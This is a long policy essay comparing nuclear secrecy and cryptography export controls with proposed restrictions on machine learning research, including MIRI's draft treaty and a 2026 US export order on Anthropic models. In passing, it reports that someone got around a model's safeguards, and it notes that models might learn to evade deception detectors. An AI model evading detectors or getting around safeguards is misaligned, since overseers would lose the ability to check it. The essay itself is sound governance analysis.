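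Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy helps explain why governments that loosen controls rarely remove them completely. He defines a secrecy regime as a combination of reasons for secrecy, everyday practices such as clearances and stamps, and institutions that maintain both. The reasons can disappear while the institutions survive. In his reply to reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), he writes that such systems are "easier to create than to un-create." For example, nobody could take back what Secretary O'Leary released under the Energy Department's openness initiative in the 1990s, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, her successors behaved more like her predecessors than like her. The born-secret law is still in force 80 years after Congress passed it.

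### Whether fields suffer most when outsiders cannot check results

Scientists often argue that errors are the worst harm caused by secrecy. In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, Quist, who trained government classifiers, writes that only a few people may review a secret report, and perhaps none of them is an expert on its subject. His example is the British navy, which chose its gun control system in secret in 1912 and 1913. Secrecy contributed to the choice of an inferior system, which badly hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Galison adds two American weapons projects, the nuclear-powered airplane and the x-ray laser, which he thinks could not have survived open review. But open projects fail too, and neither writer compares how often secret and open projects fail.

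The Manhattan Project is a serious problem for this argument, since it was extremely secretive and still succeeded. Quist's explanation is that the project employed most of the world's nuclear physics experts, so the people best able to find mistakes were already inside. The same reasoning fits the Data Encryption Standard, whose designers found a powerful attack long before the few academics in the field did. The share of capable people who can see the work probably matters more than whether it is formally secret.

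Even a large secret project can have few effective critics if its members cannot talk to one another. In open laboratories, a well-connected colleague often passes on outside news. Quist says that secret research relies mostly on written reports, perhaps because such a colleague may hold the right clearance but have no approved need to know. General Groves accepted in 1946 that secrecy might keep some scientists from doing their best work, but he thought military security mattered more.

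The statistical studies of patents and of the First World War found substantial losses when people could not build on others' results, but they did not measure undetected errors. The early errors in pellet fusion also suggest that outside criticism has limits. Lost opportunities to build on results are therefore better documented than lost opportunities to correct them, although errors may do more damage in particular cases.

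### Whether voluntary arrangements cost less

Voluntary review placed little burden on the physicists of 1940 and the cryptographers of the 1980s, since reviewers apparently held back few papers in either field. Nuclear law kept many more people out of research, and the encryption export rules led to years of lawsuits.

The voluntary arrangements did little harm to open research partly because they were too weak to stop much. Joliot could refuse to withhold his paper in 1939, and MIT sent papers to outside colleagues while the NSA was still reading them.

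Some requests were voluntary only in name, probably including those to the centrifuge companies in the 1960s and the AI companies in 2026. Such a request can do as much damage as a legal order, and it gives the recipient no right to appeal or claim compensation. It may also leave no public record, so any count of the damage will make voluntary restrictions look less harmful than they are.

The effects of legal restrictions can also be hidden. Daniels and Krige cite two legal scholars who suggested in 1967 that exporters apply for a license only when they are fairly sure of getting one. A low refusal rate would then be a poor measure of how much trade or research the rules prevent.

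How long a restriction lasts seems to matter at least as much as whether it is voluntary. Patent secrecy orders are compulsory, but the short ones did no detectable harm to later invention. A short legal order with a fixed end date may do less harm than an open-ended informal request.

### Secret subjects and licensed software

Nuclear law restricted whole subjects to people with security clearances, while the rules on cryptography mostly restricted software, not papers. Exceptions included the secrecy order on Davida's device.

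The legal basis of the rules explains part of this difference, since export controls restrict only what Americans share with foreigners. Wellerstein, who reviewed Daniels and Krige's book, points out that such controls affect far more people than official secrecy does, because they apply to everyone, not just people with access to secrets. They are also much looser, so a cryptographer under export rules could still teach, publish and find colleagues.

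The technologies also differ in how useful written information is on its own. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that written information is rarely enough to make a nuclear weapon, which also takes skill and a huge industrial effort. The written code of a computer virus, by contrast, is the finished technology. The same is true of encryption software, so officials who wanted to keep encryption from foreigners had good reason to concentrate on code. The government controlled information most strictly in the field where information alone was least useful, presumably because nuclear weapons were so much more destructive.

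Nuclear secrecy therefore mainly hurt researchers outside the government's laboratories and students who never entered the field. Cryptography controls mostly hurt people whose software had weak encryption, and companies, while academic cryptography kept growing. The clearance rule that the NSA was considering in 2026 would move cryptography toward the nuclear model.

### The best case for secrecy

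Wellerstein says the most charitable version of the argument for secrecy is that secrecy is worthwhile if it makes a nuclear weapon slower or more expensive to build and so gives diplomats more time. He does not find this crazy, but he thinks it is hard to support with evidence. Daniels and Krige likewise write that everyone accepts export controls are a "leaky bucket" that can only reduce and steer the flow of knowledge.

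Publication is also irreversible. Officials who withhold a fact can release it next year, but they cannot take back one they have released. Suppose, as an invented example, that publishing a measurement would be worth $1 million to researchers but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping someone cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

$1 trillion / 100,000 = $10 million

so a careful official would withhold it. Wellerstein considers this kind of reasoning sensible for a single fact. The problem is that officials can repeat it for thousands of facts, and the result is a huge collection of mostly unimportant secrets. The answer also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected damage is only $10,000 and the official should publish.

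Old information that no longer helps an advanced country may still help one starting a weapons program. The Belfer Center's report on the 1999 workshop notes that Iraq's secret weapons program used technologies and documents dating back to the Manhattan Project. This weakens the argument that officials can safely release whatever their main rival already knows.

Many scientists have answered that a country is safer if it stays ahead by working quickly and openly. A 1946 report on wartime research, which Quist quotes, said that "the best security lies in speed, in achievement, rather than in secrecy." A Defense Department panel later claimed that releasing wartime work on microwaves and computers had greatly increased the American lead, though that lead may have had other causes. But in 1955, after American and Soviet scientists had exchanged nuclear information in Geneva, the physicists Frederick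 Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that staying ahead would be very hard if the other side learned everything Americans knew and shared little in return.

The history of nuclear weapons only modestly supports the defenders' case. Wellerstein finds that written secrets usually had little to do with whether a country got the bomb, and many participants in the 1999 workshop agreed that fissile material was still the main barrier to a simple weapon. They thought information could be more useful to advanced countries or groups trying to improve their designs. That is a good reason to protect the details of working weapons, but a much weaker reason to restrict the physics behind them.

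The workshop broadly agreed that the government should identify its most critical secrets and guard them better, a policy its supporters call "higher fences around narrower areas." Galison objects that nobody can reliably pick out the critical facts in advance. That is a difficulty, but the mistakes would probably do less harm if officials had to justify each secret and review it on a fixed date. Congress could have adopted a rule of this kind in 1954, but it left the proposed three-year limit on Restricted Data out of the law.

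## What restricting machine learning research could cost

No government has restricted machine learning as broadly as Congress restricted nuclear information in 1946, but researchers have drafted rules that would be nearly as broad. In 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two AI models, and China proposed controls on AI technology.

### Proposals and orders so far

The most far-reaching proposal is from MIRI, an AI safety organization that fears AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban the largest training runs. It would also restrict research on better ways to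 train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. An international body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish the prohibited research.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research because limits on computing power would not stay effective for long on their own. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 top-end chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster would need about two years to complete 10²⁴ calculation steps, the size at which the treaty bans a training run. After four more years of progress at this rate, the same ability would need only 1/81 (1/3⁴) as much computing, and the cluster could reach it in about nine days.

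The United States could also classify AI research under its own law, as it does nuclear weapons research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no agency has this power today and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Enforcing the law could require a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to prove that publication would do "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge accepted such an argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear bombs can do. When they wrote, there had been no comparable demonstration with AI.

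They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. If they are right, the government could more easily restrict finished models than the ideas academics publish.

The US government has started with finished models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably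 sort its users by nationality. He calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

It is doubtful that export law allowed this. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review notes that in May 2025 the Trump administration had repealed the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The government gave way before any court settled the question.

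China's draft controls on AI exports would exempt published research. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a proposal of October 16 to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and computing clusters. The exemption would cover technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and foreigners could still use Chinese models online. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit some exports entirely, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

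This exemption may be narrower than the American exemption for fundamental research, which also covers results that researchers intend to publish. It is unclear whether a Chinese scientist could share a controlled method with a foreign coauthor before their paper came out.

### Models that might be born secret

Nuclear secrecy law may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which the government made the same argument about Howard Morland's article.

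How much of a model would be secret could depend on how its developer releases it. If a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter its answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers would be Restricted Data. Filters are very hard to enforce once people can download the weights, so some or all of the weights might be secret from the moment the model learned the dangerous information.

This theory is untested and based on a preliminary ruling, and the Act punishes disclosure only by people who intend harm or have reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a company's own warnings that its models might help people build weapons as evidence that it had reason to expect harm. That would discourage companies from testing their models for weapons knowledge and from publishing worrying results, because those results would be evidence against them.

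The theory would cause particular trouble for universities, where many researchers study models whose weights they can download. A research group has no practical way to prove that a model's billions of weights contain no nuclear secrets.

### Methods shared with medicine, climate science and statistics

MIRI's draft treaty explicitly permits research on specific uses of AI such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling. Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, though they accept the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI."

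Research on an exempt subject may still involve restricted methods. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Biologists now use related designs to predict the shapes of proteins. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. The treaty aims to stop improvements that large, even if their inventors only want to translate text.

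Statisticians would have a similar problem. Suppose one of them proves that a method can learn as much from half the data. The result could help a hospital that has few patients with a rare disease, and could also help a company train a more capable chatbot. The treaty would permit the work if it did not advance general abilities, but the statistician might not know whether it did until someone tried the method on a large model, which the treaty would restrict.

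Scientists who use AI but don't research it would also lose some freedom. Training runs above 10²² operations, which 16 top-end chips can complete in about a week, would need approval, and inspectors would check that the runs used only approved methods. A climate group could train a medium-sized model under these rules but could not test a new algorithm on it. Its chips would also stop improving. These losses would probably be modest in any one year, because today's methods would remain available, but they could become very large if the halt lasted decades.

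### Safety research

Restrictions on AI research are likely to restrict safety research too, because it uses the same models and many of the same techniques as other AI research. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need access to its weights. Other safety researchers look for ways around a model's safeguards so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. Officials issued the June order in response to a discovery of this kind.

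Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary let Anthropic's foreign employees, selected partners and the partners' foreign staff use Mythos again, as Tech Policy Press described in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Officials had evidently decided that the exclusion was unnecessary or did too much harm. The episode lasted only 18 days, so it probably did little long-term harm to safety research.

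The draft treaty could do more to protect safety research. It lists medicine and climate modeling as permitted subjects, but not safety. Studies of how existing models work would probably be allowed, but research on better ways to train models to follow instructions might not be, because models that follow instructions better are usually more capable as well.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the treaty's halt on building more advanced AI systems once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has succeeded for years. A ban that slowed this research could therefore prolong the halt. They could reply that a long halt gives researchers far more time, and that much useful work is possible with existing models. But they also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which nobody could build under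 the treaty, so researchers would have to solve those problems mostly in theory.

### Foreign students and staff

Most university research is exempt from deemed export rules because it counts as fundamental research. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees signs that the government may narrow this exemption for projects or collaborators it considers risky. A narrower exemption would greatly affect machine learning, because many of the field's students and researchers at American universities come from abroad.

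Rozenshtein thinks that controls on model weights would eventually make it very difficult for American AI companies to hire the foreign experts they need. When the government considered export controls on new technologies including AI, researchers worried that they would be unable to work with important foreign specialists, according to Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018). Their fear proved premature, because nearly all the export controls related to AI concerned chips until 2026. Such fears are more reasonable now that the government has barred foreign employees from using their own company's models.

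MIRI's treaty would treat foreign students much like their classmates, because it restricts everyone's research. But governments would monitor far more people. Officials, some of them American or Chinese, could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on closely related ones, and track where they were employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If officials extended the monitoring from the first group to the second, they would have 14 times as many people to watch. Some students would probably choose another subject to avoid being monitored.

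### University groups without lawyers

Small research groups would find the rules harder to follow than large companies would. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed to check users' nationality. A large company can pay for such checks, but for a professor with a few students and a shared computer, the cheapest way to comply may be to keep foreign students off the project or study something else.

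It would also be difficult to keep up with changes in the rules. Under the draft treaty, researchers could ask the international body whether a project was allowed, but the body could later change its definitions. American regulations have the opposite problem, because they change slowly. Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with at least 30 days of public comment in between. Together these can take

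90 + 30 + 90 = 210 days

or about seven months, unless Congress allows a faster process. Officials who expect the field to change in that time have a reason to write the rule broadly, which would catch more harmless research.

Zhang and Henderson note that a few large laboratories may be able to settle questions about nuclear secrets in private talks with the government, but smaller developers need a clear procedure. Without one, a small group might have to choose between dropping a project and fighting a lawsuit as expensive as the *Progressive* case.

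### Outside checks on companies' claims

Outsiders could not check the facts behind the June order while it was in force. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method of getting around Fable's safeguards could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Independent researchers could not compare Fable with those models and publish the results because Fable was offline. Anthropic also said officials had given it only verbal evidence. In its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, said it had helped write an open letter asking the government for a more transparent process.

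A ban on publishing training methods would make it harder, for much longer, for outsiders to check companies' safety claims. If a company says a new method makes its model safer, outside researchers can repeat the experiment on their own model only if they know the method. Under MIRI's treaty, government auditors inside selected companies might see more than academics do now. But they would report to governments in confidence, so the public would have to trust the governments instead of the companies. Critics of the Data Encryption Standard were in a similar position in the 1970s.

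### A rough estimate

The number of harmless papers lost to a restriction is roughly

*N* × *s* × *k* × *d*

where *N* is the number of machine learning papers a year, *s* is the share the rule is meant to restrict, *k* is the number of harmless papers it also catches for each one intended, and *d* is the fraction of a paper's value lost when the rule catches it.

The table assumes a round figure of 100,000 papers a year. The values of *k* come from the nuclear record. In 1947 reviewers recommended releasing at least five secret documents for each one they held back. In 1955–56 they released about one for every two that stayed secret. These ratios are only rough guides, since officials did not choose the documents at random.

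The other inputs are guesses. The narrow rule targets one dangerous subject, such as code-breaking, and delays papers for a short review. The broad rule covers most work on improving general-purpose AI, as the draft treaty might, and bans publication. The ban is assumed to destroy only half the value of a harmless paper because some of the researchers would do other useful work instead.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
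|---|---|---|
| Papers a year (*N*) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share the rule targets (*s*) | 0.5% | 10% |
| Harmless papers caught for each one intended (*k*) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Value lost per harmless paper caught (*d*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Papers caught as intended | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless papers caught | 250 | 50,000 |
| Harmless output lost | 25 papers | 25,000 papers |

The broad rule's loss is a thousand times the narrow rule's. With these inputs, the share of the field that a rule targets matters most. Changing only that share to its broad value raises the narrow rule's loss from 25 papers to 500, while changing only the spillover raises it to 250 and changing only the loss per paper raises it to 125. The assumed number of papers doesn't affect the ratio between the two rules' losses, since halving it would halve both.

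The share of papers targeted and the spillover cannot both be very large, because a rule that targeted 20% of papers and caught five harmless ones for each would catch 120% of the field. Even the broad rule in the table catches 60%.

The estimate is probably too low for both rules because it leaves out students who never enter the field and later work that would have built on the lost papers. It also treats all papers as equally valuable. The study of scientists cut off during the First World War suggests that a narrow rule could do considerable harm to research if it covered a few of the most important papers.

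### How supporters of restrictions can reply

Companies already leave much of the most advanced AI research unpublished to keep it from competitors, so a publication ban would remove less from the open literature than if they published everything. However, universities produce a larger share of the research that is still published, so they would bear more of the burden. Scher and colleagues write that much of current AI development takes place in public view, so a ban would still remove a good deal.

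Supporters can also point out that a narrow rule would spare most academics. In the table, it catches 250 harmless papers out of 100,000, and most of those would only be delayed. This is a good argument for a government that wants to protect a few code-breaking methods for a year or two. It is less useful to supporters of a complete halt, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might find an entirely different way to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict such approaches too, so their rule would have to widen if one began to look promising.

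The strongest reply is that the costs are worth paying. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering that chance by one percentage point would save

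8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million

lives on average. Some of the lost research would also have saved lives, especially in medicine, but it would have to save a great many to outweigh that benefit. Opponents would do better to question whether the risk is anywhere near 10%, or whether the treaty would reduce it.

The benefit would be much smaller if the United States acted alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and the American lead may have shrunk since then. The restrictions would hinder American researchers just as much, but for only a few months' delay.

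## Where the nuclear and cryptography cases fail as guides to machine learning

Two short arguments from history often come up in debates about restricting AI research. Supporters of restrictions point to nuclear secrecy:

1. The United States kept information about nuclear weapons secret.
2. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons.
3. Secrecy is the main reason so few have.
4. Machine learning resembles nuclear technology in the ways that made secrecy work.
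5. Therefore, secrecy would keep dangerous AI in a few hands.

Opponents point to encryption:

1. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption.
2. Strong encryption spread around the world anyway, and the government dropped most of the rules in 2000.
3. The controls therefore failed.
4. An AI model, like an encryption program, is software that anyone can copy.
5. Therefore, controls on AI will fail too.

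The nuclear argument fails at its third step, because secrecy probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, notes that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have these weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, although dozens could. The Energy Department's 1992 study mainly credited political decisions, and Kemp found that lack of access to technology was no longer holding back centrifuge programs by the 1980s. According to Vermeer, efforts to stop the spread came to focus on physical things that governments could monitor, such as fissile material and weapons tests. Some of these efforts involved sharing knowledge. Atoms for Peace, an American initiative of 1953, spread civilian nuclear technology and probably sped up proliferation, but it also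 produced much of the system that now limits it.

The encryption argument wrongly infers from the spread of encryption that the controls failed. Officials wanted to delay that spread, and the National Research Council concluded that they delayed it significantly. Vermeer also thinks the rules very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, though the people intelligence agencies worried about most could still get it. The argument's fourth step is only partly true, because anyone can copy a finished model whose weights are public, but training a new one can take thousands of specialized chips. The argument is therefore strong against trying to take back a published model but much weaker against limits on training new ones.

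### Uranium and computing power

Secrecy was never the only barrier to nuclear weapons. A government that wanted a bomb also needed uranium and an enrichment plant or reactor, which other governments could watch for or obstruct. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of advanced chips. That probably makes such projects visible to rival countries, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

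Better training methods are the main reason it could change. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes *C* chips today, that a cluster of *c* chips is small enough to escape monitoring, and that better methods divide the number of chips needed by *r* each year. The time until the small cluster can do the job is

*t* = ln(*C*/*c*) / ln *r* years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves 16 chips unmonitored, and they cite an estimate that *r* is about 3. If the model takes 100,000 chips today, an invented but plausible figure, the controls on chips last this long:

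| Yearly reduction in chips needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 22 |
| 3-fold | 8 |
| 10-fold | 4 |

These figures assume the chips don't improve and that each training run takes the same time. A research ban that slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would make the chip controls last nearly three times as long.

No advance in theory has let anyone build a nuclear weapon without kilograms of fissile material, but better algorithms can reduce the hardware needed to reach a given level of AI performance. A government guided by the nuclear case would therefore overestimate how long it could rely on controlling the physical ingredients of AI.

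The nuclear comparison also overstates how much protection a physical bottleneck gives once someone has got past it. A thief who builds a bomb from stolen enriched uranium must steal or make more to build another, but one who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Vermeer points out that nuclear programs end in physical objects, while AI development ends in digital ones. He adds that if people can eventually create dangerous models on general-purpose computers, governments may have no physical asset left to control.

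### Closing a field that is already open

Secrecy could not achieve as much in machine learning as it did in nuclear physics, because machine learning researchers have been publishing their methods for decades. Physicists began withholding fission papers when the field was little more than a year old and one editor handled nearly every important American paper. A government that restricted machine learning now could hide new results, but foreign laboratories could still build on everything already published.

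Vermeer describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to redirect while it is new but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are clear, changing it has become difficult. Nuclear fission was an unusual exception, because physicists were worrying about bombs within weeks of its discovery. By contrast, few people working on translation software in 2017 could have foreseen that a government might want to restrict their methods.

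AI research also differs from nuclear research in who pays for it. The American government funded and owned most nuclear research after 1940, so it could write secrecy into contracts and clearances. Companies lead AI research and mostly fund it themselves. Their researchers take methods with them when they change employers, which even a strict contract can't fully prevent. Companies also have customers, and industry pressure helped loosen the rules on both reactors and encryption. A restriction on AI would probably face such pressure from the start.

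Secrecy is easier in one respect when companies lead the research. The most expensive AI research is concentrated in a few companies that already keep much of it from competitors. In 2026 the NSA reportedly got three of them to pause work on code-breaking with only a request, though the companies needed the government's goodwill. A request to thousands of professors would have been much harder to make and could not have stayed secret for long.

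The loss from closing an established field is harder to judge. The total would probably be larger in machine learning than it was in nuclear physics, because machine learning has so many more researchers. But the loss to each person may be smaller. In the early 1950s a physicist outside the government's program could not learn how current reactors worked, whereas a machine learning student could still read all the existing literature.

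Reviewers of machine learning papers would also have more trouble deciding what to restrict. A nuclear reviewer could look for recognizable subjects, such as the critical mass of plutonium or the design of an enrichment plant. Machine learning papers rarely contain anything so distinctive, because the same training method can improve both a medical tool and a cyberweapon. To be sure of catching the dangerous papers, officials would have to hold back more harmless ones. Spillover rates from nuclear declassification are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for machine learning.

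### Attackers and defenders

Encryption is mainly a defense, so government limits on its strength directly harmed the people using it. Weak ciphers left over from those limits exposed web servers years later. Vermeer partly blames export-grade cryptography for the vulnerabilities researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other public safety agencies use. Restrictions on AI research would not necessarily have the same result, because much of that research can also help attackers.

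*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. One factor is whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge independently, in which case withholding it protects little and leaves defenders uninformed. Another is whether an adequate defense is possible. If it isn't, telling potential defenders about the danger does little to help them.

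AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. Security researchers often disclose software flaws because the developer can then fix the program and send the fix to its users. Publication therefore often favors defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research.

Uranium enrichment is close to the opposite extreme, because a city has no equivalent of a software patch against a nuclear bomb. AI research covers the whole range. Attackers and defenders can both use a technique for finding flaws in code, and defenders who use it first can repair their systems. A technique that made a model better at designing dangerous viruses would probably favor attackers, since producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than copying a file. For this reason, Barnett and Scher are pessimistic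 about relying on defensive technology. Research on detecting deception in AI models would mostly favor defenders, unless developers or the models themselves learned to evade the detectors.

The encryption record thus makes restrictions on research that mainly helps attackers look more harmful to security than they are. It is a better guide to restrictions on safety research and on testing ciphers. The code-breaking results of 2026 don't fit neatly into either group, because publishing them could help attackers until people replace the weak ciphers and would help defenders afterward. Delaying publication until a fixed date would suit these results better than permanent secrecy or immediate publication.

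Knowing that publication helps attackers more than defenders would not settle whether to restrict it, because publishing can also have benefits unrelated to security, which Shevlane and Dafoe leave out. A paper that helps attackers slightly and hospitals a great deal might still be worth publishing.

### Slowing a product and stopping an invention

The encryption rules governed products that already existed. Strong ciphers were in textbooks, and the government wanted to keep them out of ordinary software abroad for as long as it could. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, is meant to prevent anyone from building a kind of AI that does not yet exist.

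In one respect, the encryption record understates how well AI controls could work. Anyone with a computer could write or copy an encryption program, and Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP without a large company behind him. Training one of today's most advanced models takes a data center and the backing of a large organization. Governments' failure to contain a small program doesn't show that they could not stop a project of that size, at least while such projects need data centers.

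The encryption record also gives too much reason for optimism, because the rules could leak and still be useful. A few copies of PGP abroad did little harm to American intelligence as long as most people's messages stayed unencrypted. A treaty to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would have to work much more reliably, because one successful violation could cause the catastrophe if the treaty's supporters are right about the danger. A control that stops 95% of attempts would greatly slow the spread of a product but could fail completely to prevent an invention.

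Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 groups try to build a forbidden system over some period, and that the controls stop each of them with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that the controls stop all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so somebody succeeds about 64% of the time. To keep that chance below 10%, the controls would have to stop each group with a probability of about 99.5%. The real attempts would not be independent, because a weakness in the monitoring would help several groups at once. Strict controls might also discourage most of the 20 from trying. Still, an effort to prevent an invention can't tolerate the level of leakage that the encryption rules did.

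Preventing an invention also sacrifices more than restricting its spread. The encryption rules left Americans free to use any cipher at home, and academic cryptographers went on publishing. A halt on developing advanced AI would deny its benefits to everyone, including the countries that enforced the halt. An estimate based on the encryption rules would therefore understate the losses from such a halt, perhaps by a wide margin.

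### When AI systems do the research

In every case before 2026, people had to rediscover a secret themselves. AI systems can now do some of that work, as the code-breaking results at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest.

Faster rediscovery would shorten the time a withheld result stays secret. If AI systems made a two-year search ten times as fast, withholding the result would protect it for only about ten weeks. Anyone relying on the nuclear and cryptography cases would then overestimate how much governments gain from limiting publication. They would also overestimate how much work duplication wastes, because five laboratories repeating the search would waste one lab-year in total instead of ten.

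This effect should be strongest in mathematics, where an AI system can often find and check a result without building anything. A new way to train models usually needs experiments, and a convincing test may take many chips. Limits on chips would therefore slow rediscovery in machine learning more than in cryptography. They could also keep anyone from training more capable AI research tools.

People need access to a capable model to rediscover secrets with it, so governments may care less about papers and more about who can use the best models and for what, as the NSA's 2026 proposals for limits on commercial customers suggest. Such limits would affect researchers in every subject who use those models, whereas publication rules mostly affect the people who write the papers.

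AI could make some secrets easier to keep. The Manhattan Project needed thousands of scientists and engineers, any of whom could have leaked information. A company whose AI systems did most of its research could share the results with a much smaller staff. This advantage would disappear if someone stole the records or the models, and nobody yet knows how often that will happen.

### How people use the comparisons

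Vermeer studied nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programs. A joint statement published by Mozilla called for openness and broad access to AI, which is close to how engineers developed the Internet. Others wanted a pause like the one biologists observed in the 1970s.

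Vermeer does not consider nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption or genetic engineering a complete model for governing AI. He recommends borrowing from nuclear governance if AI poses serious risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If the risks turn out to be minimal, he considers the Internet a better guide. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers the example of genetic engineering. He treats encryption as a "cautionary tale" because strict controls put national security in conflict with the economy and failed to contain the technology.

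Considering both the nuclear and cryptography cases is more useful than picking one, but a machine learning model doesn't always fit only one of them. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, while running a stolen copy takes much less, so the same model can fit the nuclear case before a theft and the cryptography case after it. Which case fits may also change within a few years as training becomes cheaper.

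Vermeer attributes the early success of cryptography controls to the NSA's agreement with academics around 1980. The agreement prevented conflict between them for a while, but there is little sign that it protected many secrets. The better lesson may be that scientists will cooperate with a restriction that requires very little of them.

The pause on genetic engineering in the 1970s required more of researchers. Biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating dangerous microbes, then resumed the work under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Vermeer thinks the pause worked because the community was small and shared a concern about a fairly narrow technical risk. He quotes a participant who said that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed it. That statement doesn't cover secret military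 laboratories, and the Soviet Union was expanding its hidden biological weapons program during the same decade.

Later pauses had less support. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of Chinese rules. Other researchers had known about the project and had not stopped it. A 2023 open letter asking for a pause on large AI experiments had even less effect. According to Vermeer, many of the people who wrote or signed it ignored it.

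The nuclear comparison has also been used in political attacks. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an opponent of strict AI regulation, met with Biden administration officials in May 2024. He later told the journalist Bari Weiss, in The Free Press podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, that the meetings were "absolutely horrifying." TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he left believing officials wanted the government to control AI. It isn't known whom he met or how they would remember the conversation, and the administration's public measures were milder than that.

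His business partner Ben Horowitz gave a more specific account in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He said he had told a White House official that AI is math and that restricting models would amount to outlawing math. Horowitz said the official replied, "We did that in the '40s around nuclear physics," and added that some of it was still classified. The interviewer had asked about plans to classify AI progress, but Horowitz described an official saying only that the government could do so.

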